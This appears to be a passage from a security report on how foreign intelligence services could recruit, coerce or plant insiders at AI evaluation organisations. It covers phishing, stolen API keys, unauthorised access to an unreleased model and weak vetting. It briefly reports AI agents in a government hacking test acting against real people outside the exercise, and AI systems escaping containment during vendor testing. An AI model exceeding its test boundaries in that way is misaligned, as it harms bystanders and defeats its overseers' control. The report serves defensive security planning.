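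Students can also become sources or help an intelligence service find others. China's Ministry of State Security recruited Ji Chaoqun before he left to study in the United States, and had him collect information on American aerospace engineers it might recruit. He later joined the US Army and planned to become a citizen and apply to the CIA or FBI, but was arrested before he could and went to prison. An intelligence service can already find many AI evaluators' names on staff pages, but a fellow student or junior colleague could also tell it, for example, who has debts, resents their boss or is worried about a visa.

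In the longest case in the bulletin, Cuba's intelligence service recruited Victor Rocha after he graduated from Yale and before he started graduate school. He worked as a Cuban agent for more than four decades, during which he joined the State Department, served on the National Security Council and became ambassador to Bolivia. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. A young researcher at a small evaluation group could follow a similar path into a leading lab or a government institute, so a patient service might choose recruits more for where they are likely to work in ten years than for what they can reach today. Russia has taken a more direct route by placing its own officers at Johns Hopkins and Columbia as graduate students, a tactic closer to planting a false employee.

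### Pressure through family or immigration status

NCSC warns that foreign adversaries can manipulate or coerce students, professors and administrators into obtaining sensitive research. A typical attempt might begin with a call from a relative whom the police have visited. The relative passes on a small request, perhaps for a colleague's name or a copy of a draft. Larger requests follow, and the researcher realizes that the relative's job, passport or freedom depends on complying.

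That sequence is an inference, and there is little public evidence for it. The nearest case in NCSC's bulletin involved a Chinese student at a music college in Boston who stalked and threatened a fellow student from China for putting up pro-democracy flyers. He threatened to chop off her hands and to report her to China's security services so that they could go after her family. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine months in prison. He wanted to silence her, not obtain research, and the bulletin does not link him to the Chinese state. Still, a threat to report someone to the security services only works if the victim believes they would act on the report.

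An intelligence service could exploit a researcher's visa status, though none of the bulletin's cases involves this. Researchers on temporary visas may lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs, and may need their home country's consulate to renew their passports. Someone in that position has good reason to keep quiet about an approach, particularly if colleagues might wrongly suspect anyone born in China.

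The shortage of cases is less reassuring here than for phishing. Fake companies leave websites, and malicious emails leave files that a security company can analyse. A phone call between a mother and her son leaves very little evidence, and a son who reports it to the police may put his mother in greater danger.

### Phishing emails

Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people run malicious software or hand over their passwords, and spear phishing tailors those messages to particular recipients. Universities have long been targets. In March 2018 American prosecutors indicted nine hackers working for the Mabna Institute, which NCSC describes as sponsored by the Iranian government. The hackers allegedly broke into about 8,000 accounts and took 31.5 terabytes of academic data from at least 144 American universities and 176 in other countries.

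The campaigns against AI experts have been much smaller. In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint found one that apparently targeted fewer than ten people, all with a direct connection to a single leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint's *Security Brief* does not name. The sender used a free email account and posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool at work, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. The sender expressed interest in reaching "technical personnel" and included a compressed file called "some problems".

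The file contained a shortcut that launched a script, which displayed a harmless document while installing SugarGh0st RAT in the background. A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere, and this one could record keystrokes and send out data. Proofpoint did not consider the malware or its delivery sophisticated, and it reported no successful infection.

The link to China was suggestive but weak. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0stRAT, an older program that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use. Analysts at Cisco Talos, another security group, had already suggested that SugarGh0st's operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint found similar traces of the language in earlier campaigns but no further evidence for the attribution. It thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to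 a specific state objective with high confidence. Dark Reading's news article *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* was firmer and called the attacker "likely Chinese", partly because a Chinese state group had used a previous version of the malware. But attackers can reuse a program that has circulated for years, so its origin is weak evidence of who sent a particular email.

The campaign is also weaker evidence about academics than some coverage implies. Proofpoint wrote of targets in universities, industry and government, but the people it counted were all connected to one organisation. In other SugarGh0st campaigns, Cisco Talos did find academic decoys, including a conference registration form and the abstract of a research paper.

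In July and August 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 emailed American government offices, think tanks and academic organisations concerned with US-China economic policy. The emails appeared to come from the US-China Business Council or from the chair of the House committee on competition with China, according to The Hacker News (2025). The committee itself warned that the hackers had impersonated its chair, John Moolenaar, during US-China trade talks, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* (2025). The attribution is more specific than in 2024 because researchers have tied TA415 to a named private government contractor in Chengdu, as SecurityWeek reports.

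AI policy experts became targets of impersonation emails in 2026. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the emails to TA419, a group it describes as aligned with China. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for comments on the military's use of the company's Claude models. In July it impersonated the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker and Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and invited people to join an AI advisory committee or contribute to a report on export controls.

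*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) explains how the July attack worked. The first email contained only an invitation to talk, with no link. Once the target replied, the attackers sent a shortened link that led through several websites to what looked like a Microsoft OneDrive page. The page showed a fake browser window with a Microsoft login. The victim was partly dealing with Microsoft's real systems through this window, so the password and the usual second check, such as a code on a phone, both worked. The attackers captured the session information that the login created, which can let them into the account without logging in again.

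One recipient was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off", checked with others in the field and learned that the sender was an impostor. The campaign targeted fewer than ten people, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets, which matched known Chinese intelligence priorities. It did not directly tie the group to the Chinese government, and Otto notes that Proofpoint's report did not state whether any account was compromised. China denies carrying out cyberespionage.

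Proofpoint concluded that the group seemed interested in American policymaking as well as technology theft. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that anyone wants evaluators' test results, but the same method would be easy to use against evaluators. They expect emails from Anthropic staff about Claude, so a forged one would look even more natural to them than to a policy analyst. Other states also pose as people researchers would be glad to hear from. Iranian hackers routinely pretend to be scholars or journalists, and a North Korean group has pretended to be reporters seeking comment, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

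### Cases involving evaluators

There appears to be no public case of a foreign intelligence service recruiting or coercing a member of an AI evaluation organisation. The closest incident is a theft from METR that nobody has publicly attributed to a state. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys, which programs use like a password to access an AI model, and used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). A later campaign failed to reach METR's internal data.

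METR (2026) traced the theft to a researcher's personal instance, a computer outside METR's infrastructure. Staff noticed a large jump in model usage that no evaluation could explain. They cut off the researcher's access, replaced the organisation's credentials and told the AI company concerned. An outside security consultant checked their findings, and METR concluded that the attackers had taken only the one key. Such heavy use looks more like ordinary crime than espionage, since a spy would have good reason to use a stolen key sparingly. Because the heavy use is what exposed the theft, someone who sent a few dozen questions a day to an unreleased model might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

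Apollo Research, an AI evaluator, says in a job advertisement for an *AI Security Researcher* that its heavy use of AI agents makes it "both a target and a testbed". That is a reason to hire security staff, but the advertisement does not report an attack by a foreign state.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence either way, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that foreign services have recruited n evaluators, and that each case has had a chance d of becoming public by now. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them is

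(1 − d)ⁿ

If there were three recruits and each had a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that none would be exposed would be 73%. Someone who first thought there was a 20% chance of three recruits and an 80% chance of none should lower the 20% only to about 15% after hearing of no cases. The figure would fall to 19% if each recruit's chance of exposure were 2%, and to 3% if it were 50%. The absence of known cases is therefore strong evidence only if most spies are caught quickly. These numbers are invented, but the real chance of exposure is probably low, at least for recent cases. Rocha spied for more than four decades before his conviction. Lieber had a Chinese contract by 2012, and a jury convicted him in 2021. METR's team at Anthropic has had employee-like access only since October 2026.

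The lack of public reports of approaches to AI evaluators could equally mean that states were not interested, since few evaluators had much worth stealing before 2026. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies singled out academics, journalists and think tank staff but did not mention AI evaluators. They might have done so if they had seen many approaches to evaluators by then, though agencies also keep quiet about cases they are still investigating.

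Failed approaches would be the most likely early sign of targeting, but someone has to recognise and report them. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, includes the account of an engineer in Google's AI division who said a woman had approached him at a New York gym. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He found this odd and told Google's security team, and later learned that she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected incidents of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. At a small nonprofit, the same engineer might have had nobody to tell and would probably not have learned that she was a suspected spy.

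Defence contractors and universities cleared for classified work have to report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. In its 2026 report, according to IANS, the agency counted more than 22,000 of these reports, down from about 32,000. But the number of incidents it identified as foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology rose from just over 2,700 to about 2,900. So even where reporting is compulsory, the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of attempts. An evaluator with no classified contracts is outside that system, and an approach that its staff dismiss may never be recorded.

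## Contractors, research access and false job applicants

A foreign service can get a lab's secrets without approaching anyone. AI companies lend files, logins and instructions to outside researchers and contractors, often for only a few weeks, and some of this material has leaked. Technology companies have also hired people who applied under false names.

### The LLaMA leak

The weights of LLaMA, Meta's set of four language models, leaked in early 2023. Researchers applied for them through a Google Form, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, and Meta decided each request individually. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after requests opened. Someone also proposed adding the link to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, beside Meta's application form, to "save bandwidth".

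It is unclear how closely Meta checked the applicants. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". That June, the two senators leading the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. The leaker could have been an approved researcher, an applicant who lied on the form, or somebody who got a copy from either. The leaker acted deliberately, but a spy would have had good reason to keep the files private.

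Stricter vetting would probably not have prevented the leak, and Meta's larger mistake was to send out copies at all. Suppose Meta had approved 500 researchers (an invented figure), each with a 0.5% chance of passing the files on. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. To bring that down to 5%, Meta would have needed researchers with only a one-in-10,000 chance each, and no background check can measure risk that precisely.

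Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were already keeping their latest models behind consumer products or programming interfaces. If an evaluator with that kind of access shares a login, other people can use the model until the developer notices and cancels the login, but they do not get a copy of the model. A repeat of the LLaMA leak would require an evaluator to hold the weights, which almost none do.

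### Data vendors

Developers of closed models still send much other material outside the company. They pay data vendors, which hire freelancers to write and grade the answers that a model learns from and give them instructions. In 2025 *Business Insider* found a spreadsheet of such instructions from the vendor Surge AI, meant for people helping to train Anthropic's Claude. It was in an open Google Drive folder until the reporters pointed it out, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The spreadsheet listed websites the freelancers could use, such as Bloomberg and Harvard University, and others they had to avoid, such as *The New York Times* and Reddit, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*.

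This was carelessness, and a rival would have learned little from the list. Anthropic's explanation is more worrying. The company said its vendor had created the spreadsheet without its involvement, and that it hadn't known the file existed. A developer can't restrict access to a file it doesn't know about, and evaluators also produce notes and draft findings that the developer never sees.

In spring 2026, attackers breached Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed the breach, which came through LiteLLM, a free software library. The attackers had hidden malicious code in a version of the library, so an organisation could let them in by installing it. Meta suspended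 its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The attackers may have obtained details of how the labs train their models.

Vetting Mercor's staff would not have prevented this. Anyone who installs free software has the same weakness, and that probably includes every evaluator. States use the technique too. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found that hackers linked to North Korea had tampered with a package that programmers download about 100 million times a week. CrowdStrike also attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China-linked groups, and warned that these groups try to reach their victims' customers. A small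 evaluator with logins at several labs would be an obvious way for such a group to reach those labs, though that is an inference from attacks on other kinds of company.

### The contractor who could reach Mythos

Details from the Mercor breach soon helped a group of hobbyists find an unreleased model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. It offered the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations so they could fix their systems first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement.

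One member of the forum had a valid login from contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. According to extracts from the article on Slashdot, a technology news site, the Mercor breach had revealed the format Anthropic used for other models' online locations, and the group used it to guess this model's location. The group asked Mythos to build simple websites and avoided anything to do with hacking, hoping Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

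A contractor deliberately used real credentials, not stolen ones, for something they were never meant to cover, apparently out of curiosity. An earlier theft by other people supplied a detail the contractor needed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems.

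This case is closer than METR's stolen key to what a foreign intelligence service might want from an evaluator. Someone with permission to test certain models could also use one meant for very few outsiders, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. A spy with the same login could have asked the model about hacking and would not have told a reporter. But the group could apparently only query the model, so Anthropic could end the leak by closing the account.

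Evaluators were also only a small part of the exposure. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive who thinks thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos. He also believes China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he offers is the hobbyists' success. Anthropic had already revealed the model's existence through a security lapse that left details in a publicly accessible database.

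Another problem with outside testers came up that summer. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three developers were all linked to one outside company. The incidents were failures to contain AI systems during testing, not model thefts, but they show how a weakness at one vendor can affect several labs, as it would if a thief got into an evaluator's shared files.

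### How false applicants get hired

Unlike the Mythos contractor, who apparently had a real job under a real name, North Korean remote workers get jobs by pretending to be someone else. American officials have warned about them since May 2022, when the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI issued joint guidance. *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates*, a New York State Bar Association article, summarises the official warnings. The workers act on behalf of the North Korean state, which receives their salaries in violation of sanctions. Officials estimate that the schemes have earned between $250 million and $600 million a year worldwide since 2018.

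The method usually has five steps:

1. **Identity.** The applicant invents a person or borrows a real one. GovTech, in a sponsored article, describes fake LinkedIn profiles of freelancers supposedly from South Korea, Japan or Latin America. Some fraudsters post fake job adverts to collect real candidates' CVs and personal data, according to FBI reporting cited in Experian's *Safeguarding Your Business from Employment Fraud*.
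2. **Interview.** The applicant interviews by video, sometimes with software that changes their face and voice as they speak. Experian, which has a commercial interest in identity fraud, notes that this does not take expensive equipment.
3. **Laptop.** The employer ships a computer to an address in the United States. An accomplice there keeps it running, often alongside many others in a "laptop farm", and the worker controls it from abroad. To the employer, the worker seems to be logging in from an American home.
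4. **Access.** The worker receives the same passwords and files as any other new employee. American accomplices may also open bank accounts to receive the wages and then send the money abroad.
5. **Extraction.** Wages are the main goal, but some workers are also believed to seek source code, trade secrets or customers' data.

The scheme prosecuted in *U.S. v. Chapman* brought in more than $17 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *Laptop Farms Highlight Identity Fraud Risks Of Remote Work* (2026). The law firm adds that AI-generated identities and faked video interviews are making such fraud cheaper and more convincing. In a report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2025) also found that fraudsters were using AI to create false identities.

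Anthropic wrote in the filing for its November 2026 share offering, quoted by Constantin, that it too had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The company was describing something that had already happened, though companies also list many risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the quoted sentence, Anthropic did not give the number of applicants, mention North Korea, or say whether any applicants were hired.

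These schemes change the earlier calculation of which targets are worth a state's effort. For a North Korean worker, V includes the salary, so an employer can be worth deceiving even if it has no secrets. An evaluator with only black-box access can therefore be a target, even if it might seem too unimportant for a spy. Once hired, the worker also has the evaluator's logins and could use or sell them.

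### Would it work on a small evaluator?

There seems to be no public case of a false applicant getting a job at an AI evaluation organisation. The Mythos case is evidence that evaluation contractors can misuse their access, but not that anyone has lied about their identity to become one. How well false applications would work against a small evaluator therefore has to be inferred from how it hires.

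Remote hiring is the clearest weakness, since the method depends on the employer never meeting the worker in person. An evaluator that interviews by video and posts out a laptop runs the same risk as any software company. Requiring people to come to an office makes an evaluator much harder to fool. Embedded assessments are also a poor target for this method, because an impostor would have to turn up at the lab. False applicants are a more realistic threat to freelance and remote work, where access is usually more limited.

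Short contracts could help or hinder an impostor, depending on the motive. An impostor who wants a salary would prefer a permanent job, but one who wants to query a single unreleased model may need only two weeks, and an employer has little reason to spend weeks vetting someone for so short a contract. Short contracts also create more accounts to close. Hurel and colleagues separately list the risk that access outlasts the contract, which they call "access persistence". It is greatest where logins do not expire with the contract.

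Evaluators often need specialists, such as virologists, whom nobody on their staff knows, and the Mercor breach may have made such people easier to impersonate. Bindley (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that lawsuits allege the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The interviewees are experts who freelance for AI companies. An impostor could use the data to copy a real biologist's face, voice and career history, though there is no known example of this. A background check on the name might well come back clean because the biologist has done nothing wrong.

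Hiring through personal networks probably offers the best protection against an invented person. AI evaluation is a small field, and someone at a 30-person organisation may well know an applicant's former supervisor or co-author. Alex Engler, the former White House official, exposed a fake invitation by asking other people in the field. A single call to someone who has met the real biologist could also expose a borrowed identity. But a friend's recommendation is much weaker evidence about a person's loyalties than about their name and ability. Victor Rocha, the Cuban agent who became an American ambassador, didn't need a false name, and a warm reference might lead an employer to skip checks it would run on a stranger.

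Fellowships bring junior researchers into the field for a few months. Young applicants have short CVs, so there is less to check and less to contradict an invented past. An in-person fellowship offers a protection that a fully remote one lacks, because the fellow spends months in an office with a mentor and other fellows, which would be hard for someone who applied using another person's face.

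## Background checks and security staff at evaluators and universities

At least one leading evaluator, METR, runs background checks. In a February 2026 description of its security measures, METR mentioned "background and reference checks during hiring" but gave no further detail about them. Most of the description covers rules on what staff can see, discuss and install, which probably do more to stop a spy than the checks do.

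### METR's controls

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to restricted to the people on a particular project. Staff mark documents and chat channels with their level, so nobody has to remember how sensitive they are. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, the team assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and uses the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating the model can query it or read its answers.

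Separating projects limits what a single insider can take. If six of METR's 25 technical staff are testing a particular model, a spy who recruits one of the 25 at random has a 24% chance of getting someone who works on it. A better-informed spy would first find out who the six are, so METR has good reason to keep their names secret. The codenames offer less protection, because everyone on the project knows what they stand for. They mainly prevent accidental leaks, such as a visitor overhearing a developer's name at lunch.

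New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in a one-to-one training session. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks. Confirming that METR has no access to one model can help an outsider work out by elimination which model it does have. A meeting title may appear on a screen outside the room, and a bet on a prediction market can reveal what the bettor knows. This training should help staff avoid giving information to an intelligence officer who asks friendly questions at a conference, but it would not stop an employee who wants to share it.

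METR staff log in with FIDO2, a standard that replaces passwords with a cryptographic key, often stored on a small physical device. The key responds only to the genuine website, so most fake login pages can't use it to gain access. METR also restricts most services to approved computers and controls which programs those computers can run. These measures are very effective against a thief who impersonates an evaluator, but they do little more than make it harder for a real evaluator who has become disloyal to install copying tools or work from an unmonitored laptop.

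Logging is the control most likely to expose such a person. METR collects logs from most of its systems in one place, where software searches them for signs of a hijacked account or unauthorised access to data. If nobody resolves an alert within 12 hours, the system escalates it. An insider who suddenly downloads thousands of transcripts might set off an alert, but one who reads their own project's transcripts at a normal pace and remembers the important parts would look like any other employee.

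The theft of METR's API key a month later tested some of these controls. According to METR, the attackers broke into the server of a researcher who was running AI agents behind an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app had silently turned off its login check. The attackers asked one of the agents for its API key, got it and used it for three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own large evaluations also cause heavy use and strange errors, and because the developer had given it free credits, so no bill arrived.

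Separation between projects kept the thieves from getting unreleased models or confidential documents, because the researcher had no access to them. The monitoring was much less effective, and METR has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems and added alerts for unusual spending and use.

A mistake in May also showed that the separation between projects does not protect files stored in the wrong place. METR accidentally left open a way to query a database that was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but some results from sensitive models had ended up in it. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes that the hackers probing its systems at the time never discovered it.

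### What a Type I certificate covers

METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is an American auditing standard under which an independent accountant examines how an organisation protects its clients' data. In a Type I audit, the accountant judges whether the organisation has suitable controls in place on a particular date, but not whether staff keep following them afterwards. A Type II audit also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

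Neither type of audit is a search for spies. An organisation can meet the standard with an ordinary commercial background check.

METR does not say what its background checks cover, whether contractors go through them, or whether it repeats them. It does not mention finances, foreign contacts or a procedure for reporting a suspicious approach. It may address all of this but keep the details confidential, as Delaney and colleagues recommend for labs.

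### What other evaluators publish

Apollo Research has published less than METR about its staff, but roughly as much about its principles. Its policy (Apollo Research, 2023) described internal tools that hide which company's model a researcher is testing; an engineer might see only "model 1". This goes further than METR's codenames, because some of the people doing the work may not know whose model it is. The policy also called for confidentiality agreements with everyone involved in a collaboration.

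Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to giving sensitive information to as few people as practical, and lists access controls, physical security and logging. At the time, Apollo was working towards SOC 2 Type II certification and ISO 27001, an international security standard. The published norms do not mention staff screening, but Apollo offers partners further details of its security programme on request. Six Apollo staff will spend four months working inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). As a partner, OpenAI may know a good deal more about them than the public does.

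SecureBio's published principles show why screening matters more clearly than how it is done. SecureBio asks developers for models without safety filters or safety training, so the people running its tests can discuss dangerous biology freely with those models. METR and Apollo are a poor guide to how SecureBio screens these people, or to screening at Redwood Research, Irregular and university groups, because companies, charities and professors with a few doctoral students hire very differently.

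Evaluators have said much more about the access they want. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They ask for access equal to that of a developer's "highly privileged employees", including the same systems, data and physical spaces. They also want independence, transparency, a range of evaluators and protection from retaliation. None of these five conditions requires evaluators to screen their own staff. The omission is understandable, since the signatories call the list incomplete and were writing to persuade companies to grant access. But a developer could reasonably reply that its privileged employees had to pass checks to get that access.

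### How many people work on security

Job adverts give a rough idea of how many people are available to do this work. METR had hired a security lead by the end of July 2026 and planned to add a full-time engineer, with more help from its outside consultant. METR's *Chief Information Security Officer* advert, from September, describes security as "becoming its own dedicated team". The new chief would take over work "spread across teams" and deal with gaps that "currently have no owner". The salary of about $402,000 to $579,000 suggests that METR takes the problem seriously and can pay to fix it. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advert lists designing automated reviews of who has access to what as part of the job.

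Apollo Research had three people on its infrastructure and security team in August 2026, according to its *Security Engineer* advert, and they presumably maintained its servers as well as handling security. In its *Security Operations Engineer* advert earlier that year, Apollo sought someone to build operational security "from the ground up" in London. The August advert describes the hiring process, from a take-home test to an interview with the chief executive, but does not mention a background check. This is weak evidence that Apollo does not run them, since many employers run checks after making an offer and do not advertise them.

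METR and Apollo Research both worry about insiders, but often mean AI agents. METR expects pressure from "external actors and internal agents". Apollo's new engineer will deal with "a novel insider risk that didn't exist before", namely the AI agents its staff use for work. Elsewhere Apollo also names human adversaries, both internal and external, but its advert for a security researcher lists experience with insider-threat programmes only as a bonus. The duties in METR's two adverts and in Apollo's advert for a security engineer are overwhelmingly technical, and none of the three mentions vetting staff. A good cloud engineer would not necessarily know what to do if a colleague's brother were arrested abroad, though an operations manager may handle vetting instead.

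### What each check can catch

Of the three kinds of insider in the table, recruited and coerced insiders often turn after years of honest work, while planted insiders are already working for a foreign service when they apply. The table's entries are judgements, not measured success rates.

| Check | What it covers | Recruited | Coerced | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the applicant is who they claim to be | No | No | Yes, if the name is false or borrowed |
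| Criminal record | Past convictions | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| References | Whether former colleagues know and recommend the person | Rarely | Rarely | Often, if the career is invented |
| Finances | Debts and unexplained income | Sometimes | Only if debt is the means of pressure | Rarely |
| Foreign contacts | Relatives, travel and business ties abroad | Sometimes | Can identify the risk in advance | Sometimes |
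| Government clearance | Most of the above, plus official records and often an interview | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Continuous review | Changes in circumstances or behaviour after hiring | Best chance | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A criminal-record check is probably the most familiar kind of background check. It is close to useless against espionage, though it can identify someone with a history of fraud.

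A check at hiring can do little about someone who changes later. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files three years after joining the company, so a check at hiring could not have found his negotiations with a Chinese start-up. Continuous review involves repeating some of the earlier checks, asking staff to report new foreign ties and watching how they use their access. It might have found the negotiations, or at least the unusual copying. For a small evaluator it is the most expensive check, because somebody has to do it every month.

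The opposite case is an applicant from North Korea who uses a false identity. Checks at hiring have a good chance of catching the deception, while continuous review might find only that the employee is productive and never turns on the camera.

Only foreign-contact checks aim to address coercion before it starts. American arms-export rules offer one model, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI labs adapt. Under those rules, employers look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. Such a check would flag someone with elderly parents in Shanghai, along with a great many other AI researchers, nearly all of whom have never heard from an intelligence officer. The employer learns who might come under pressure, but not who already has. It can then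 offer the person help, keep them away from a particular project or refuse to hire them, though refusing to hire such people would waste a lot of talent.

A proposal published in Just Security would match the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most lab employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official blacklists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for biological or hacking risks, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including questions about money and continuous review. The proposal is for labs, but many evaluators do the same work as the middle group, and by its standards a reference and a clean criminal record would not be enough for them.

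### California's disclosure law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act makes foreign-influence checks harder for private employers in the state. These include evaluators as well as labs, since METR works in Berkeley and Apollo has an office in San Francisco. An employer that pays an outside firm to compile a report on an applicant's background must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report.

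These are sensible protections for an ordinary job. If an investigator confuses an applicant with someone of the same name, the applicant can see the mistake and correct it. But according to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. "A counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate," Lyons said.

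A planted applicant who read the report would learn which of their connections the investigator had found, and their handlers could correct the story before the next application. Even the description of the inquiry could reveal which subjects the investigator plans to examine. The law allows these checks, and an honest applicant loses nothing by knowing about them, but the law makes them least useful against trained spies, who are also the most likely to pass them.

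The largest labs have former intelligence officers who can make inquiries themselves, without relying on an outside firm's report. A nonprofit with 30 staff almost certainly has to pay an outside firm, so the law probably widens the gap between evaluators and labs. A Just Security article suggests leaving the sensitive information with the government, which would send the employer only a recommendation.

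### Government evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its recruits have to meet the British government's baseline standard, which covers identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions. Posts with more sensitive access require a formal clearance. For the Security Check level, officials also look at the person's credit history and search police and MI5 records. For Developed Vetting, the highest of the usual levels, an officer also interviews the person at length about money, relationships and foreign ties.

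The search of MI5 records makes the biggest difference, because a private investigator can find out that an applicant once worked for a consultancy in Singapore, but only an intelligence service is likely to know that the consultancy is a front. Under SEAD-4, the US government's guidelines for security clearances, officials consider foreign influence, loyalty to another country and financial vulnerability.

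The clearance process is far from foolproof, as Victor Rocha's long career as a Cuban agent shows. It can also take months, which would be a problem for an evaluator with two weeks to test a model before its release.

Giving staff security clearance does not make the rest of an evaluator's work secure. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, limited the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's official authority on cyber security, helped with the changes. METR also had serious security problems in 2026, but it had to hire a consultant for help.

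### Who screens university researchers

In American universities, screening mostly depends on federal funding. Researchers who apply for a federal grant must disclose all their sources of research funding, and the government bars them from what it calls malign foreign talent programmes. Universities that receive large amounts of federal research money must also run research security programmes. Speakers described these rules at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025). The funding agency decides whether a researcher's foreign ties are a problem. Publishing a paper with a scientist in China is not by itself enough for the Pentagon to refuse a grant.

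The grant disclosure process is meant to find hidden obligations, such as the Chinese contracts that Charles Lieber and James Patrick Lewis concealed. A researcher who is under pressure but has no foreign contract has nothing to disclose. The process also begins when a researcher applies for a grant, not when they gain access to a secret, so a university group that tests an unreleased model using a developer's free credits and a private donation may never go through it.

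The Department of Energy's national laboratories work more like a secure employer. They screen everyone who enters their sites or uses their networks, according to Paul Doucette of Battelle, which helps run several of them. Doucette told the workshop that the department rejects about 10% of foreign nationals' requests for access. This is evidence that the screening affects who gets access, but not that the people rejected were spies.

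### Two overseers for 27,000 awards

Requiring researchers to disclose their funding does little good if nobody reads the disclosures. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) examined this problem. The report was classified at the time, but journalists later obtained a declassified version through a records request. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that the inspector general found two overseers too few to vet more than 27,000 academic research awards, and that the Pentagon had not asked for more staff.

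If two people reviewed every award once a year, each would have to review 54 every working day. The military's grant offices could have done some of the work, but they had problems too. About 80% of the Air Force transactions in the inspector general's sample lacked documents that can reveal conflicts of interest. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had also failed to check annually whether researchers named in progress reports had joined banned talent programmes.

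These findings concern paperwork, and the inspector general did not measure how much research was stolen. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a researcher with a Pentagon grant has already passed a careful check.

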